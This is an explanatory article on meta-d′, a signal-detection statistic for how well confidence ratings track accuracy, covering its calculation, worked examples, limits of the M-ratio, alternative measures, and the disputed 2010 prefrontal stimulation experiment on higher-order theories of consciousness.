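# Meta-d′ as a measure of metacognition in humans and language models

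## What meta-d′ measures and how it is calculated

Meta-d′ (read "meta-d-prime") is a statistic for measuring metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own thinking. It measures how well an observer's confidence ratings separate their correct answers from their errors, in the same units psychologists use for performance on the task itself. On each trial of an experiment, the observer first makes a judgment, such as which of two patterns appeared on a screen (the type 1 task), and then rates their confidence that the judgment was right (the type 2 task).

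Meta-d′ first appeared in a 2010 brain-stimulation experiment by Rounis and colleagues. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) fully described it in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, where they argued that existing measures mixed up metacognition with response habits and skill at the task. In their visual experiment, observers' confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect responses almost as well as their performance allowed, though the shortfall was statistically significant. Researchers have since applied the method outside vision, most recently to language models, as in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026).

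"The best that their performance allowed" has an exact meaning here, and understanding meta-d′ mostly means understanding where that limit comes from.

### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity are largely separate properties of confidence ratings. Someone who gets 90% of the questions in a long quiz right and says "90% sure" after every one is perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches the proportion correct. But their metacognitive sensitivity is zero, because the ratings don't help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

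A second person might say "100%" after every right answer and "99%" after every wrong one. Their sensitivity is perfect because the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones without error. Their calibration is poor because none of the answers they rated at 99% is right. One standard index of calibration, which *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) adopts from research on probability judgment, is the average squared gap between stated probability and actual proportion correct, with each confidence level weighted by how often the person used it. If the second person gets 60% of the questions right, their index is 0.4 × 0.99², or about 0.39. The first person scores 0, which is the ideal.

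Metacognitive bias is the tendency to give high or low confidence regardless of accuracy. Fleming and Lau describe a hypothetical person who can introspect normally but rates every trial "low" out of shyness. Many experiments use a confidence scale from 1 to 4. Calibration is meaningless on such a scale because a "4" is not a probability that can be compared with accuracy, but sensitivity and bias are still meaningful.

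The method needs many trials with a rating on each because one overall rating cannot separate what people know about themselves from what they are willing to report. For example, if a researcher asks people to rate their memory from 1 to 10 and compares the answer with a memory test, a large discrepancy might mean that they don't notice their forgetting, or only that they are reluctant to admit it.

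Many researchers have correlated trial-by-trial confidence ratings with accuracy, especially in the study of memory, where the usual choice was a coefficient called gamma. Fleming and Lau explain that such correlations shift when an observer merely becomes more or less willing to say "high confidence", so two groups could be equally good at spotting their own errors and still get different scores.

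### The signal detection model

Psychologists had earlier met the same difficulty in the type 1 task, and they used signal detection theory to solve it. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example. People study 25 faces and then see those 25 mixed with 25 new ones, answering "old" or "new" to each. Participant A calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old". Participant B calls 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones "old". According to signal detection theory, their memories are equally good, but B is more willing to say "old". This lowers B's accuracy to 74%, compared with 84% for A, and makes B's memory look worse.

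The account runs as follows. Each stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence, a single number x, and noise makes that number vary from trial to trial. Call the two kinds of stimulus S1 and S2. Across trials, the evidence from each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The S1 distribution has its centre at −d′/2 and the S2 distribution at +d′/2, so d′ is the distance between them in standard deviations. The observer answers "S2" whenever x exceeds a criterion, c, and "S1" otherwise. The hit rate is the proportion of S2 trials on which the observer answers "S2", and the false alarm rate is the proportion of S1 trials on which they wrongly give that same answer. From those two proportions,

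d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it. Both of Wixted's participants come out with a d′ of about 2. A has c = 0, midway between the distributions, and B has a c of about −1. Sensitivity and bias now have a number each.

### Adding confidence

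Evidence far from c strongly favors one answer, while evidence close to c could have come from either stimulus. The model therefore represents confidence with further criteria on the same axis, on either side of c. A high/low rating requires two confidence criteria, and the observer reports high confidence in "S2" if x lies above the upper one and high confidence in "S1" if x lies below the lower one. A four-point scale requires three confidence criteria on each side.

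By analogy with the type 1 rates, the type 2 hit rate is the proportion of correct answers that get high confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the proportion of errors that get high confidence. If the confidence scale has more than two levels, the researcher can set the cutoff for "high" at each level in turn (2 and up, then 3 and up, and so on), and each cutoff gives one pair of rates. Plotting hit rate against false alarm rate gives the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC2, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 if every correct answer gets higher confidence than every error.

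Researchers have tried putting the type 2 rates into the d′ formula, but the resulting measure, type 2 d′, works poorly because the formula assumes two normal distributions of equal width. The evidence on correct and error trials isn't distributed that way. When the observer answers "S2", the correct trials come from the part of the S2 distribution above c, which is a bell curve with its left end cut off. The errors come from the part of the S1 distribution above c. If c lies midway between the distributions, that part is only a tail, which is highest at the criterion and falls from there. Galvin and colleagues worked out these shapes in 2003.

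Changing the criteria alone can greatly change type 2 d′. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) modelled an ideal observer with d′ = 1 and varied only the criteria, leaving the observer's access to their own evidence unchanged. Type 2 d′ went from 0.40 to 0.95 while all the hit and false alarm rates stayed within an ordinary range. With more extreme criteria, it fell below zero or rose above d′.

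But the same fact about the shapes also supplies the solution. Once d′ and c are known, so are both pieces of both bell curves, and nothing about the ideal observer's type 2 ROC curve remains open. For "S2" answers, with a confidence criterion at k,

type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type 2 false alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. Each numerator is the chance that a stimulus produces evidence beyond k, and each denominator the chance that it produces evidence beyond c. Moving k slides the observer along the curve. It cannot put them on a different one.

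### A worked example

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give an example that is easy to follow by hand. In it, d′ = 2, c = 0, and the confidence criteria are at −1 and +1. The S2 distribution is centred at 1, so 50% of it lies above the upper confidence criterion and 84% lies above c. The type 2 hit rate for "S2" answers is therefore 0.50/0.84, or 0.59. The S1 distribution is centred at −1, so about 2.3% of it lies above the upper confidence criterion and 15.9% lies above c, which gives a type 2 false alarm rate of 0.14. "S1" answers give the same two rates because the layout is symmetrical.

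An equally ideal observer on a harder task, with d′ = 1, has to move the confidence criteria out to about ±1.20 to keep the type 2 false alarm rate at 0.14. About 24% of the S2 distribution lies beyond +1.20 and 69% lies above c, so the type 2 hit rate is only 0.24/0.69, or about 0.35. This observer's metacognition is still ideal, but the harder task provides less evidence to use. If the observer were purely guessing, correct answers would be due to chance, and introspection could not distinguish them from errors.

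Raw measures of metacognitive sensitivity therefore rise with task performance. For ideal observers with c = 0, AUROC2 is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. This difference reflects the difficulty of the task rather than better insight in the second observer.

Suppose next that a real person has d′ = 2 and c = 0, and gives high confidence to 14% of their errors and only 35% of their correct answers. Over a thousand trials they get about 841 right, as the ideal observer with d′ = 2 would, but they are highly confident in about 293 of those, compared with 500 for the ideal observer. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal signal-detection observer would need to produce the observed confidence data, which for this person is 1. Dividing it by their d′ of 2 gives the M-ratio, here 0.5, which is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, or metacognitive sensitivity relative to what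 task performance would allow.

| Observer | d′ | Type 2 false alarm rate | Type 2 hit rate | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, easier task | 2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 2 | 1 |
| Ideal, harder task | 1 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Real person, easier task | 2 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 |

The people in the last two rows have the same meta-d′, so their ratings are equally informative about which answers to trust, but one of them had half as much evidence to work with. Whether they are equally good at metacognition depends on whether we mean absolute or relative type 2 sensitivity. Maniscalco and Lau treat these as distinct constructs, and researchers have to decide which one they want to measure.

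### Fitting meta-d′ to data

When confidence is rated only as high or low and behaviour is symmetrical, as in the example, a single point determines the curve. Real data have several confidence levels and some sampling noise, and no ideal observer matches them exactly, so the researcher looks for the one that matches best.

The raw material is a set of counts: how often the observer gave each confidence rating, separately for each combination of stimulus and response. A four-point scale with two stimuli and two responses makes sixteen counts. The standard method is maximum likelihood. For any candidate set of values (meta-d′, plus a full set of confidence criteria), the model yields a probability for each rating given the stimulus and the response. The fitting program searches for the values that maximise

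Σ (number of trials with that rating, stimulus and response) × log(model probability of that rating, given that stimulus and response)

with the sum running over all the cells. Because these probabilities are conditional on the response, the proportion of correct answers doesn't enter this sum. Only the spread of confidence within correct answers and within errors does.

The search has two constraints. First, the criteria must stay in order along the axis, so that "very confident" starts farther from c than "fairly confident". Second, the hypothetical ideal observer must have the same response bias as the real observer, which is complicated because the two will usually differ in d′. Maniscalco and Lau use the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, and require meta-c′ = c′.

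To show why, they start with an observer with d′ = 3 and c = 1. The S2 distribution is centred at 1.5, so the criterion is two thirds of the way from the midpoint to that centre. If d′ falls to 1, the centre moves to 0.5. Leaving c at 1 would then put the criterion well beyond the centre, turning a mild preference for "S1" into a drastic one. If the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the criterion, another common index of bias, were held constant instead, c would rise to 3. Holding c′ at 1/3 puts the criterion at 0.33, which is again two thirds of the way to the centre.

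The program fits the curves for "S1" and "S2" answers together but doesn't pool them first, because pooling can make a change in confidence criteria look like a change in metacognition. For example, if the earlier observer with d′ = 2 shifts the confidence criteria from ±1 to −1.5 and +0.76, the pooled false alarm rate stays at 0.14 but the pooled hit rate drops from 0.59 to 0.54. Metacognition seems to have got worse, even though the observer is still on the same curve for each kind of answer. Meta-d′ stays the same because the method counts this only as a change of criteria. Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge that this is a choice. Someone who thinks good metacognition includes keeping one consistent standard of confidence across both answers would want a measure built on the pooled curve, closer to the approach of Galvin and colleagues.

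The model places some practical limits on the use of meta-d′. When hit or false alarm rates are near 0 or 1, a few trials can greatly change z, and with it meta-d′. Barrett and colleagues recommend using the measure only where the type 2 rates for each response, and the type 1 rates implied by the fit, lie between 0.05 and 0.95. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* points out that the standard analysis also allows only two possible stimuli, and Fleming and Lau assume a roughly constant level of difficulty. The two distributions also need to have the same width. The software permits unequal widths, but Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, now advises against using them for most purposes. This is because researchers usually estimate the widths from the confidence ratings, and a difference in width can look just like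 a difference in metacognition between the two answers.

Small samples are another problem. Many experiments have few trials per person, which leaves some cells in the table of counts empty. Researchers usually add a small correction to the counts, but this can distort the estimate. In 2017 Stephen Fleming released HMeta-d, a hierarchical Bayesian version that estimates the M-ratio of a group and its members together, so the estimates for people with noisy data also draw on data from the rest of the group. *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, a drug study that used HMeta-d, lists its advantages as greater statistical power, proper treatment of uncertainty about the group, and no need for those corrections. The developers now recommend fitting the model with its successor, the R package *hmetad*, by O'Neill and Fleming.

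### What a low value means

To test the procedure, Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with deliberately impaired metacognition. The observer had d′ = 2 and c = 0 and rated confidence on a four-point scale, with criteria at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on either side of c. The choice between S1 and S2 depended on the evidence x, but the confidence rating depended on a copy of x with added noise of standard deviation 1. When the noise moved the copy to the other side of c, contradicting the choice already made, the observer gave the lowest rating. Without the added noise, meta-d′ would have equalled d′. Over ten million trials, the fit returned a meta-d′ of 1.07, for an M-ratio of about 0.54, and the fitted type 2 ROC curve lay close to the simulated one.

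So meta-d′ reflects the noise but does not measure it directly. The noisier copy alone would support a d′ of 2/√2, or about 1.41, and meta-d′ was well below that. A low value also does not show that noise was the cause. An observer with a perfectly clean copy of the evidence, but whose standard for "high confidence" varies from trial to trial, would also get a reduced meta-d′, and Fleming and Lau note that the measure cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. Maniscalco and Lau call it "descriptive but not explanatory". They see this as partly a strength, because researchers can use meta-d′ without first settling how people produce confidence ratings, which is still unresolved.

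The same caution applies to the common interpretation of the M-ratio, that a value of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost by the time of the confidence rating. This is a fair way to read the scale, but it describes the ideal observer who would match the data. The real observer may have lost no evidence but applied it inconsistently. The M-ratio can also exceed 1. Barrett and colleagues modelled an observer who must choose quickly but keeps gathering evidence before rating confidence. Meta-d′ then exceeded d′, as it should, because the rating was based on more information than the choice.

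When d′ is small, the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) is unstable, because a modest error in d′ can change it greatly. Some researchers take its logarithm, and others use the difference, meta-d′ − d′. The M-ratio has nonetheless become the dominant measure in the field, according to *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, largely because it is meant to remove the influence of task performance.

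## Whether meta-d′ isolates metacognition from task performance

Raw meta-d′ does not isolate metacognition from task performance, since it rises with d′ even for an ideal observer. The measure claimed to be independent of performance is the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. This division completely removes the effect of d′ for an ideal observer. Whether it does so for real people depends on how closely their confidence ratings follow the model, which can only be determined from data.

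In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Dobromir Rahnev tested 17 measures on six large datasets from earlier experiments, which all used two-choice perceptual tasks with confidence ratings. Rahnev first checked that the measures respond to metacognition. Lowering the recorded confidence by one point on some correct trials and raising it by one point on some errors reduced all 17 measures. In one dataset, altering 6% of the trials lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

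### Dependence on difficulty

Three of the datasets, with 970 people in total, included easier and harder stimuli. Lowering the contrast of a pattern, for example, should make it harder to see without changing anyone's capacity for introspection. Rahnev compared scores on the hardest and easiest trials using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). From the hardest to the easiest trials, raw meta-d′ rose by 2.47, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ therefore removes nearly all of the dependence on difficulty and slightly overcorrects.

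Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ does worse, and the difference fell by 0.58 because of how it is calculated. Someone whose meta-d′ is always half their d′ has a difference of −0.5 when d′ is 1 and −1 when d′ is 2, so their metacognition seems to get worse as the task gets easier. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d′ of about zero at every difficulty, so their difference is about −d′ and also falls as the task gets easier.

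Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found the same pattern across people instead of across stimuli, using a public collection of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants. Because d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio, an error in estimating d′ can produce a spurious negative correlation between d′ and the M-ratio. Guggenmos avoided this by calculating d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half. The M-ratio still fell slightly as d′ rose, with a regression coefficient of −0.08, compared with −0.17 for the difference between meta-d′ and d′. The hierarchical Bayesian version of the M-ratio did no better than the difference, at −0.19. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the linear trend, but a weak negative rank correlation remained when Guggenmos pooled all participants.

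A correlation across people is harder to interpret than the effect of changing stimulus contrast, because people who are good at a task might really have better or worse insight into it. Correcting for d′ would then remove a real difference. Rahnev's comparison mostly avoids this problem because it varies the stimulus, and it also shows a small negative effect.

A staircase procedure can equalise performance by making the stimuli harder after correct answers and easier after errors. But this mixes easy and hard trials, and people can then get a higher M-ratio just by noticing which trials are easy. Guggenmos gives the example of patients whose concentration fluctuates more than a control group's. The staircase would make larger adjustments for the patients, which could make their metacognition look better than it is.

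### Dependence on confidence bias

To test whether measures of metacognition are affected by metacognitive bias, Rahnev used a method by Xue and colleagues that recodes the same confidence ratings in two ways. On a four-point scale, the first recoding lowers ratings of 2, 3 and 4 by one, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 1, 2 and 3. The second lowers only the top rating, giving 1, 2, 3 and 3. Average confidence is higher under the second recoding, but the trials and answers are identical, so a measure unaffected by bias should give the same value for both.

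For an ideal observer, meta-d′ would be the same under either recoding, because each recoding deletes one confidence criterion and the remaining points still lie on the same type 2 ROC curve. In three datasets of people's ratings, however, the M-ratio was higher under the high-confidence recoding, with an effect size of 0.27, and raw meta-d′ was higher by 0.44. Ratings near the decision criterion apparently give somewhat different values of meta-d′ from ratings far from it.

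Bias towards one of the two answers seems to matter less. One experiment shifted this bias with rewards and with information about which stimulus was more likely, and none of the 17 measures changed significantly. But the experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Reliability

A measure can be free of these influences and still be too noisy to use. One check is split-half reliability, the correlation between scores from a person's odd and even trials. Rahnev found that it averaged 0.42 across the measures with 50 trials in each half, 0.86 with 100, and 0.97 with 400. The standard formula for test length predicts that doubling the trials from 50 to 100 would raise reliability only to about 0.60, so the figure for 100 trials may be optimistic.

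Guggenmos had found much lower reliability for the M-ratio, at most about 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials per half and about 0.7 with 400 to 600. Rahnev's explanation is that many of those experiments mixed several conditions. Reliability also varied with how people gave their ratings. In experiments with at least 400 trials, it averaged 0.83 when people reported choice and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated confidence afterwards.

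The M-ratio has low test-retest reliability, which measures how consistent scores are across days. In the one suitable dataset, with 70 people tested over six days, its reliability was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for d′ with 400 trials. Raw meta-d′ was more reliable than the M-ratio, but possibly only because it reflects d′. If the high split-half reliabilities are right, much of the instability comes from real changes between days, since noise within a session would have lowered split-half reliability too.

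Low reliability is most harmful in studies of individual differences, such as those that correlate people's M-ratios with brain structure. On average, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5, the brain measurement is perfectly reliable, and the M-ratio has a reliability of 0.42, the observed correlation will average about 0.32. A study needs about 29 people to detect a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power, and more than 70 to detect one of 0.32.

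Within-person comparisons are less affected by these problems. If each participant does both conditions in the same session, stable differences between people cancel out, and so does much of the day-to-day change. Reliability also depends on how much people differ from each other, but a within-person comparison can detect an effect even when they don't differ, as long as the effect is large compared with the noise in each person's score.

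### Where the interpretation can fail

Even a precise M-ratio can be misleading if the two evidence distributions have different widths. If the S2 distribution for the earlier observer (d′ = 2, c = 0, confidence criteria at ±1) widens to a standard deviation of 1.5, the observer still rates confidence from exactly the evidence used for the choice.

| Answer | Correct answers with high confidence | Errors with high confidence |
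|---|---|---|
| "S1" or "S2", equal widths | 59% | 14% |
| "S2", wider S2 distribution | 67% | 14% |
| "S1", wider S2 distribution | 59% | 36% |

After widening, confidence separates correct answers from errors much better for "S2" than for "S1". Fitting the two answers separately while assuming equal widths would indicate better metacognition for "S2", though the observer has lost no information in either case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that equal widths are a safer assumption when people tell two stimuli apart than when they say whether a stimulus is present. When they simulated a large difference in width, meta-d′ varied more with the observer's criteria, but it was almost always correctly above or below d′.

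The z-score of the type 2 false alarm rate is unstable when the rate is extreme. For someone who makes 30 errors, it rises by 0.08 if the number rated with high confidence goes from 15 to 16, but by 0.33, about four times as much, if the number goes from 1 to 2. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had values above 1.5. In experiments with under 200 trials, these shares were 4% and 10%.

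In simulations with 50 trials per person, Barrett and colleagues found that excluding people with rates outside 0.05 to 0.95 biased meta-d′ downwards. Excluding only people with rates of exactly 0 or 1 biased it upwards, but by less. In another example with 300 trials, the bias was close to zero under both rules, and the stricter rule greatly reduced the variance. The choice of rule later mattered in the dispute over the 2010 brain-stimulation experiment.

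Evidence that arrives after the choice can push the M-ratio far above 1. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) simulated a chooser with a d′ of 1 and a "rater", the same person after the choice. The rater saw a noisy copy of the chooser's evidence plus an extra signal about the stimulus. The M-ratio was 1.7 when the extra signal was weak and 4.5 when it was strong. Such values are hard to interpret as efficiency, because d′ no longer limits what the rater could know.

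The same possibility makes ordinary M-ratios harder to interpret. In *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, Mamassian and de Gardelle separate the noise that degrades confidence from the "boost" that new information gives it. When people rate confidence only as high or low, many combinations of noise and boost produce identical data. In one of their examples, an ideal observer is indistinguishable from someone who has full access to the stimulus but very noisy confidence. An M-ratio of 1 could therefore mean that there was neither noise nor boost, or that the two cancelled out. Researchers can estimate the two separately if they use more confidence levels or more stimulus strengths.

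### Alternatives and their assumptions

One response is to model the noise in confidence ratings and measure it directly. Shekhar and Rahnev's lognormal meta-noise model (2021) assumes that choices follow ordinary signal detection theory but that the confidence criteria shift from trial to trial. The model draws these criteria from a lognormal distribution, which keeps them from crossing the decision criterion. It uses the size of the shifts, called meta-noise, as the measure of metacognition.

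CASANDRE, a model by Boundy-Singer and colleagues, locates the fault in people's knowledge of their own reliability. As *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* sets it out,

confidence = (evidence − decision criterion) / estimated noise

The evidence is the same signal that determines the choice. People can only estimate how noisy it is, and meta-uncertainty measures how uncertain that estimate is. Someone with high meta-uncertainty sometimes underestimates the noise and so treats weak evidence as strong.

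Both models can fit several difficulty levels at once, which the M-ratio cannot. But both parameters can only be positive, so neither model can represent a person who gains information after the choice. The parameters also seem to measure different things. Rahnev found that people's scores on the two had correlations of only 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in three datasets. It is also unclear which model is right. Shekhar (2023) compared models of confidence on three large experiments. Of the existing models, the meta-noise model fitted best in two experiments and another fitted best in the third, but a new hybrid that included lognormal noise fitted better than these models in all three.

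Rahnev's effect sizes for these measures, averaged over the datasets, are as follows.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Meta-uncertainty appears to be the measure least affected by task difficulty, but this may partly reflect noise, since noisy measures tend to produce small effect sizes whether or not they depend on difficulty. In the test with spoiled ratings, its precision was a little over half the average of the other measures.

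Dayan takes the opposite approach and assumes almost nothing about how people produce ratings. His measure, meta-I, is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, or how much a rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer was right:

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain.

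One participant in Dayan's example answered 855 of 998 trials correctly, so the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct was 0.593 bits before seeing the confidence rating. The participant gave 420 answers with high confidence, of which 415 were right, leaving 0.093 bits of uncertainty, and 578 with low confidence, of which 440 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. The average of these, weighted by how often each rating occurred, is 0.499 bits, so meta-I, the reduction in uncertainty, is about 0.094 bits.

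Raw meta-I also depends on performance. It is low when people are guessing and when they are nearly always right, because then there is little uncertainty left to remove. Dayan therefore offers two normalised forms. Meta-I1r divides meta-I by that of an ideal signal-detection observer with the same d′, much as the M-ratio does, and so brings back the assumptions of that model. Meta-I2r divides meta-I by H(correct), which gives the share of the uncertainty that the ratings removed, about 16% for this participant. In the simulation with an M-ratio of 1.7, the ratings drew on more information than the choices but still didn't identify most of the errors, so meta-I1r was 2 but meta-I2r was only 0.12.

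Meta-I ignores the order of the ratings, so someone who consistently used "1" for certainty would not score lower. It gives higher scores to people who make good use of a finer scale, which complicates comparisons between experiments with different scales. Estimates of mutual information from small samples are also biased and need correcting. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* has since applied the approach to face matching.

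### Which measure to use

Rahnev, who co-developed meta-noise, still recommends the M-ratio as the default, because no alternative clearly beat it across the tests. He expects measures based on explicit models to replace it eventually. He advises researchers to use several measures, and to repeat the analysis with meta-noise or meta-uncertainty if difficulty or confidence bias could explain a result. Tasks should have one difficulty level and a d′ above 1, with at least 100 trials per person, or 400 for studies of individual differences. Guggenmos suggests aiming for about 80% correct.

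Other researchers are less willing to keep the M-ratio as the default measure. Rausch and Hellmann, in *Why we no longer trust in default measures of metacognitive efficiency*, identify the independent truncated Gaussian model as the only model of confidence under which the M-ratio controls for task performance as expected. In this model, which is a literal reading of the meta-d′ formulas, the observer makes a choice and then draws new evidence for the confidence rating from a bell curve cut off at the criterion. Few would defend this as an account of how people form confidence. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) uses simulations to examine the M-ratio under different models. Meyen, Göppert and Franz, in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, likewise argue that measures based on a signal detection model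 can fail to separate metacognitive performance from task performance.

These objections are compatible with Rahnev's results. The M-ratio's dependence on difficulty was small on average in the perceptual tasks he examined, but the way the ratio is constructed doesn't guarantee that it will be small in other tasks or populations. A difference in M-ratio between two groups is therefore much better evidence about metacognition when the groups have similar d′ and similar average confidence than when their performance differs.

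## Metacognitive sensitivity as a test of higher-order theories of consciousness

Rounis and colleagues introduced meta-d′ in 2010 to test the idea that people consciously see something only when they are in some way aware of seeing it. If this is right, disrupting that awareness should make people worse at judging their own perception but not at the perceptual task itself. Meta-d′ should therefore fall while d′ stays the same.

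### The argument

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the subject suitably represents being in it. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* supports this with the everyday observation that we don't regard a thought, perception or feeling as conscious if the person having it is wholly unaware of it. For example, a driver might brake at a red light without noticing that they saw it. On this view, the driver perceived the light, but not consciously. Lau and Rosenthal (2011) reviewed the experimental evidence for these theories in *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*.

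The argument from the theory to the experiment has four steps:

1. A perception is conscious when the subject suitably represents having it.
2. Confidence or visibility ratings that track accuracy express that representation.
3. So if meta-d′ changes while d′ stays the same, the subject's awareness has changed, though the perception itself has not.
4. The representation depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Disrupting this area should therefore lower meta-d′ and spare d′.

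The motivating case is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess much better than chance about stimuli there. They may also be unable to tell which of their guesses were right. In *HMeta-d*, Stephen Fleming suggests that disrupted higher-order representations could explain both this inability and the lack of visual experience.

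According to *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012), Ko and Lau (2012) proposed that people set their criterion for reporting a stimulus using what they have learned about the strength and noise of their own visual signals. A lesion that weakens these signals could leave a patient with a criterion that is far too strict, so they keep answering "not seen" even though the signals still guide their guesses.

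However, blindsight is an imperfect model for the experiment. An overly strict criterion is a bias, so it would not by itself lower meta-d′. Researchers can't estimate meta-d′ at all for a patient who rates every trial "not seen".

It is also unclear whether blindsight patients lack visual experience. *The nature of blindsight* describes two main views of the condition, as perception without consciousness or as degraded conscious vision. On the second view, patients may deny seeing because their faint experience is so unlike normal sight. Attempts to produce blindsight in healthy people face the same problem. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* notes that researchers can't easily show that participants are completely unaware of a stimulus, because participants may be underreporting what they see.

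### The 2010 experiment and the attempt to repeat it

Rounis and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the cortex. They stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, with 300 rapid pulses over 20 seconds on each side. Researchers believe this pattern, called theta-burst stimulation, suppresses activity for up to 20 minutes, so participants can do the task after the pulses stop.

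The 20 participants saw a square and a diamond side by side for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask that made them harder to see. With one response, they reported which shape was on which side and whether the shapes looked "clear" or "unclear" compared with other trials. A staircase procedure adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Each person did the task before and after both real and sham stimulation.

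After real stimulation, participants gave lower visibility ratings to shapes they had identified correctly. As predicted, meta-d′ − d′ fell by about 0.4 relative to the sham condition, while task performance did not change.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to repeat the earlier experiment in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, using the original software with a few changes. Participants chose between "random guess" and "at least some confidence". The control was real stimulation at the top of the head instead of a sham, because prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch, and people who notice the difference may respond as they think the researcher expects.

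The first experiment assigned 90 people to five groups, including a prefrontal group, a control group and a group with stimulation of the parietal cortex, farther back in the brain. Bor and colleagues excluded 27 people with hit or false alarm rates outside 0.05 to 0.95, where meta-d′ is unstable, and another ten for low accuracy or problems with the stimulation. This left 12 people each in the prefrontal and control groups. Meta-d′ − d′ rose by 0.06 in the prefrontal group relative to the control group, and no other group showed an impairment either.

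In the second experiment, 27 people received prefrontal stimulation. Those whose meta-d′ − d′ changed by at least 0.4 in either direction came back another day for control stimulation. Of the 17 people with usable data, three had a decrease of at least 0.4 and four had an increase of at least 0.4. The theory predicts that people will get worse after prefrontal stimulation and stay the same after control stimulation, but no one showed this pattern.

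This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six of the seven who came back also changed by more than 0.4 after the control stimulation. The measure was evidently too noisy for any one person's scores to show much. The group average, which is more informative, rose by 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.35 calculated from the individual scores. This rules out an average fall as large as the original one, but not a smaller fall.

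Combining the prefrontal data from both experiments gave a Bayes factor of 0.34, meaning the data were about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had an effect like the one reported in 2010. By convention, this is borderline evidence for no effect.

### The dispute over exclusions

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters objected in 2018 that the exclusions were unnecessary. Maniscalco had worked on the original experiment. According to *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the critics used simulations to argue that keeping the excluded participants would not increase false positives, so removing them only reduced the chance of finding a real effect. They also pointed out that the first experiment gave a positive result when it included everyone. In that analysis, meta-d′ − d′ fell by 0.29 in the prefrontal group and rose by 0.45 in the control group, with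 a one-tailed p of 0.037 (0.03 in the later reply).

Bor and colleagues replied that the false positive rate does not matter if meta-d′ no longer measures metacognition in those participants. Applying the same exclusion rule to the original experiment would cut its sample from 20 to 7. Their own positive result was also no longer significant when they fitted meta-d′ by maximum likelihood (p = 0.66) or with HMeta-d (p = 0.65) instead of the original least-squares method. A test that did not assume normally distributed data gave p = 0.19.

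The strongest point in the reply seems to be that the result did not hold under other estimators. If stimulation had changed how well ratings tracked accuracy, the change should not depend so heavily on the fitting method. The argument that the control group's improvement drove the result is less convincing, since the prefrontal group's fall of 0.29 accounted for more than a third of the difference.

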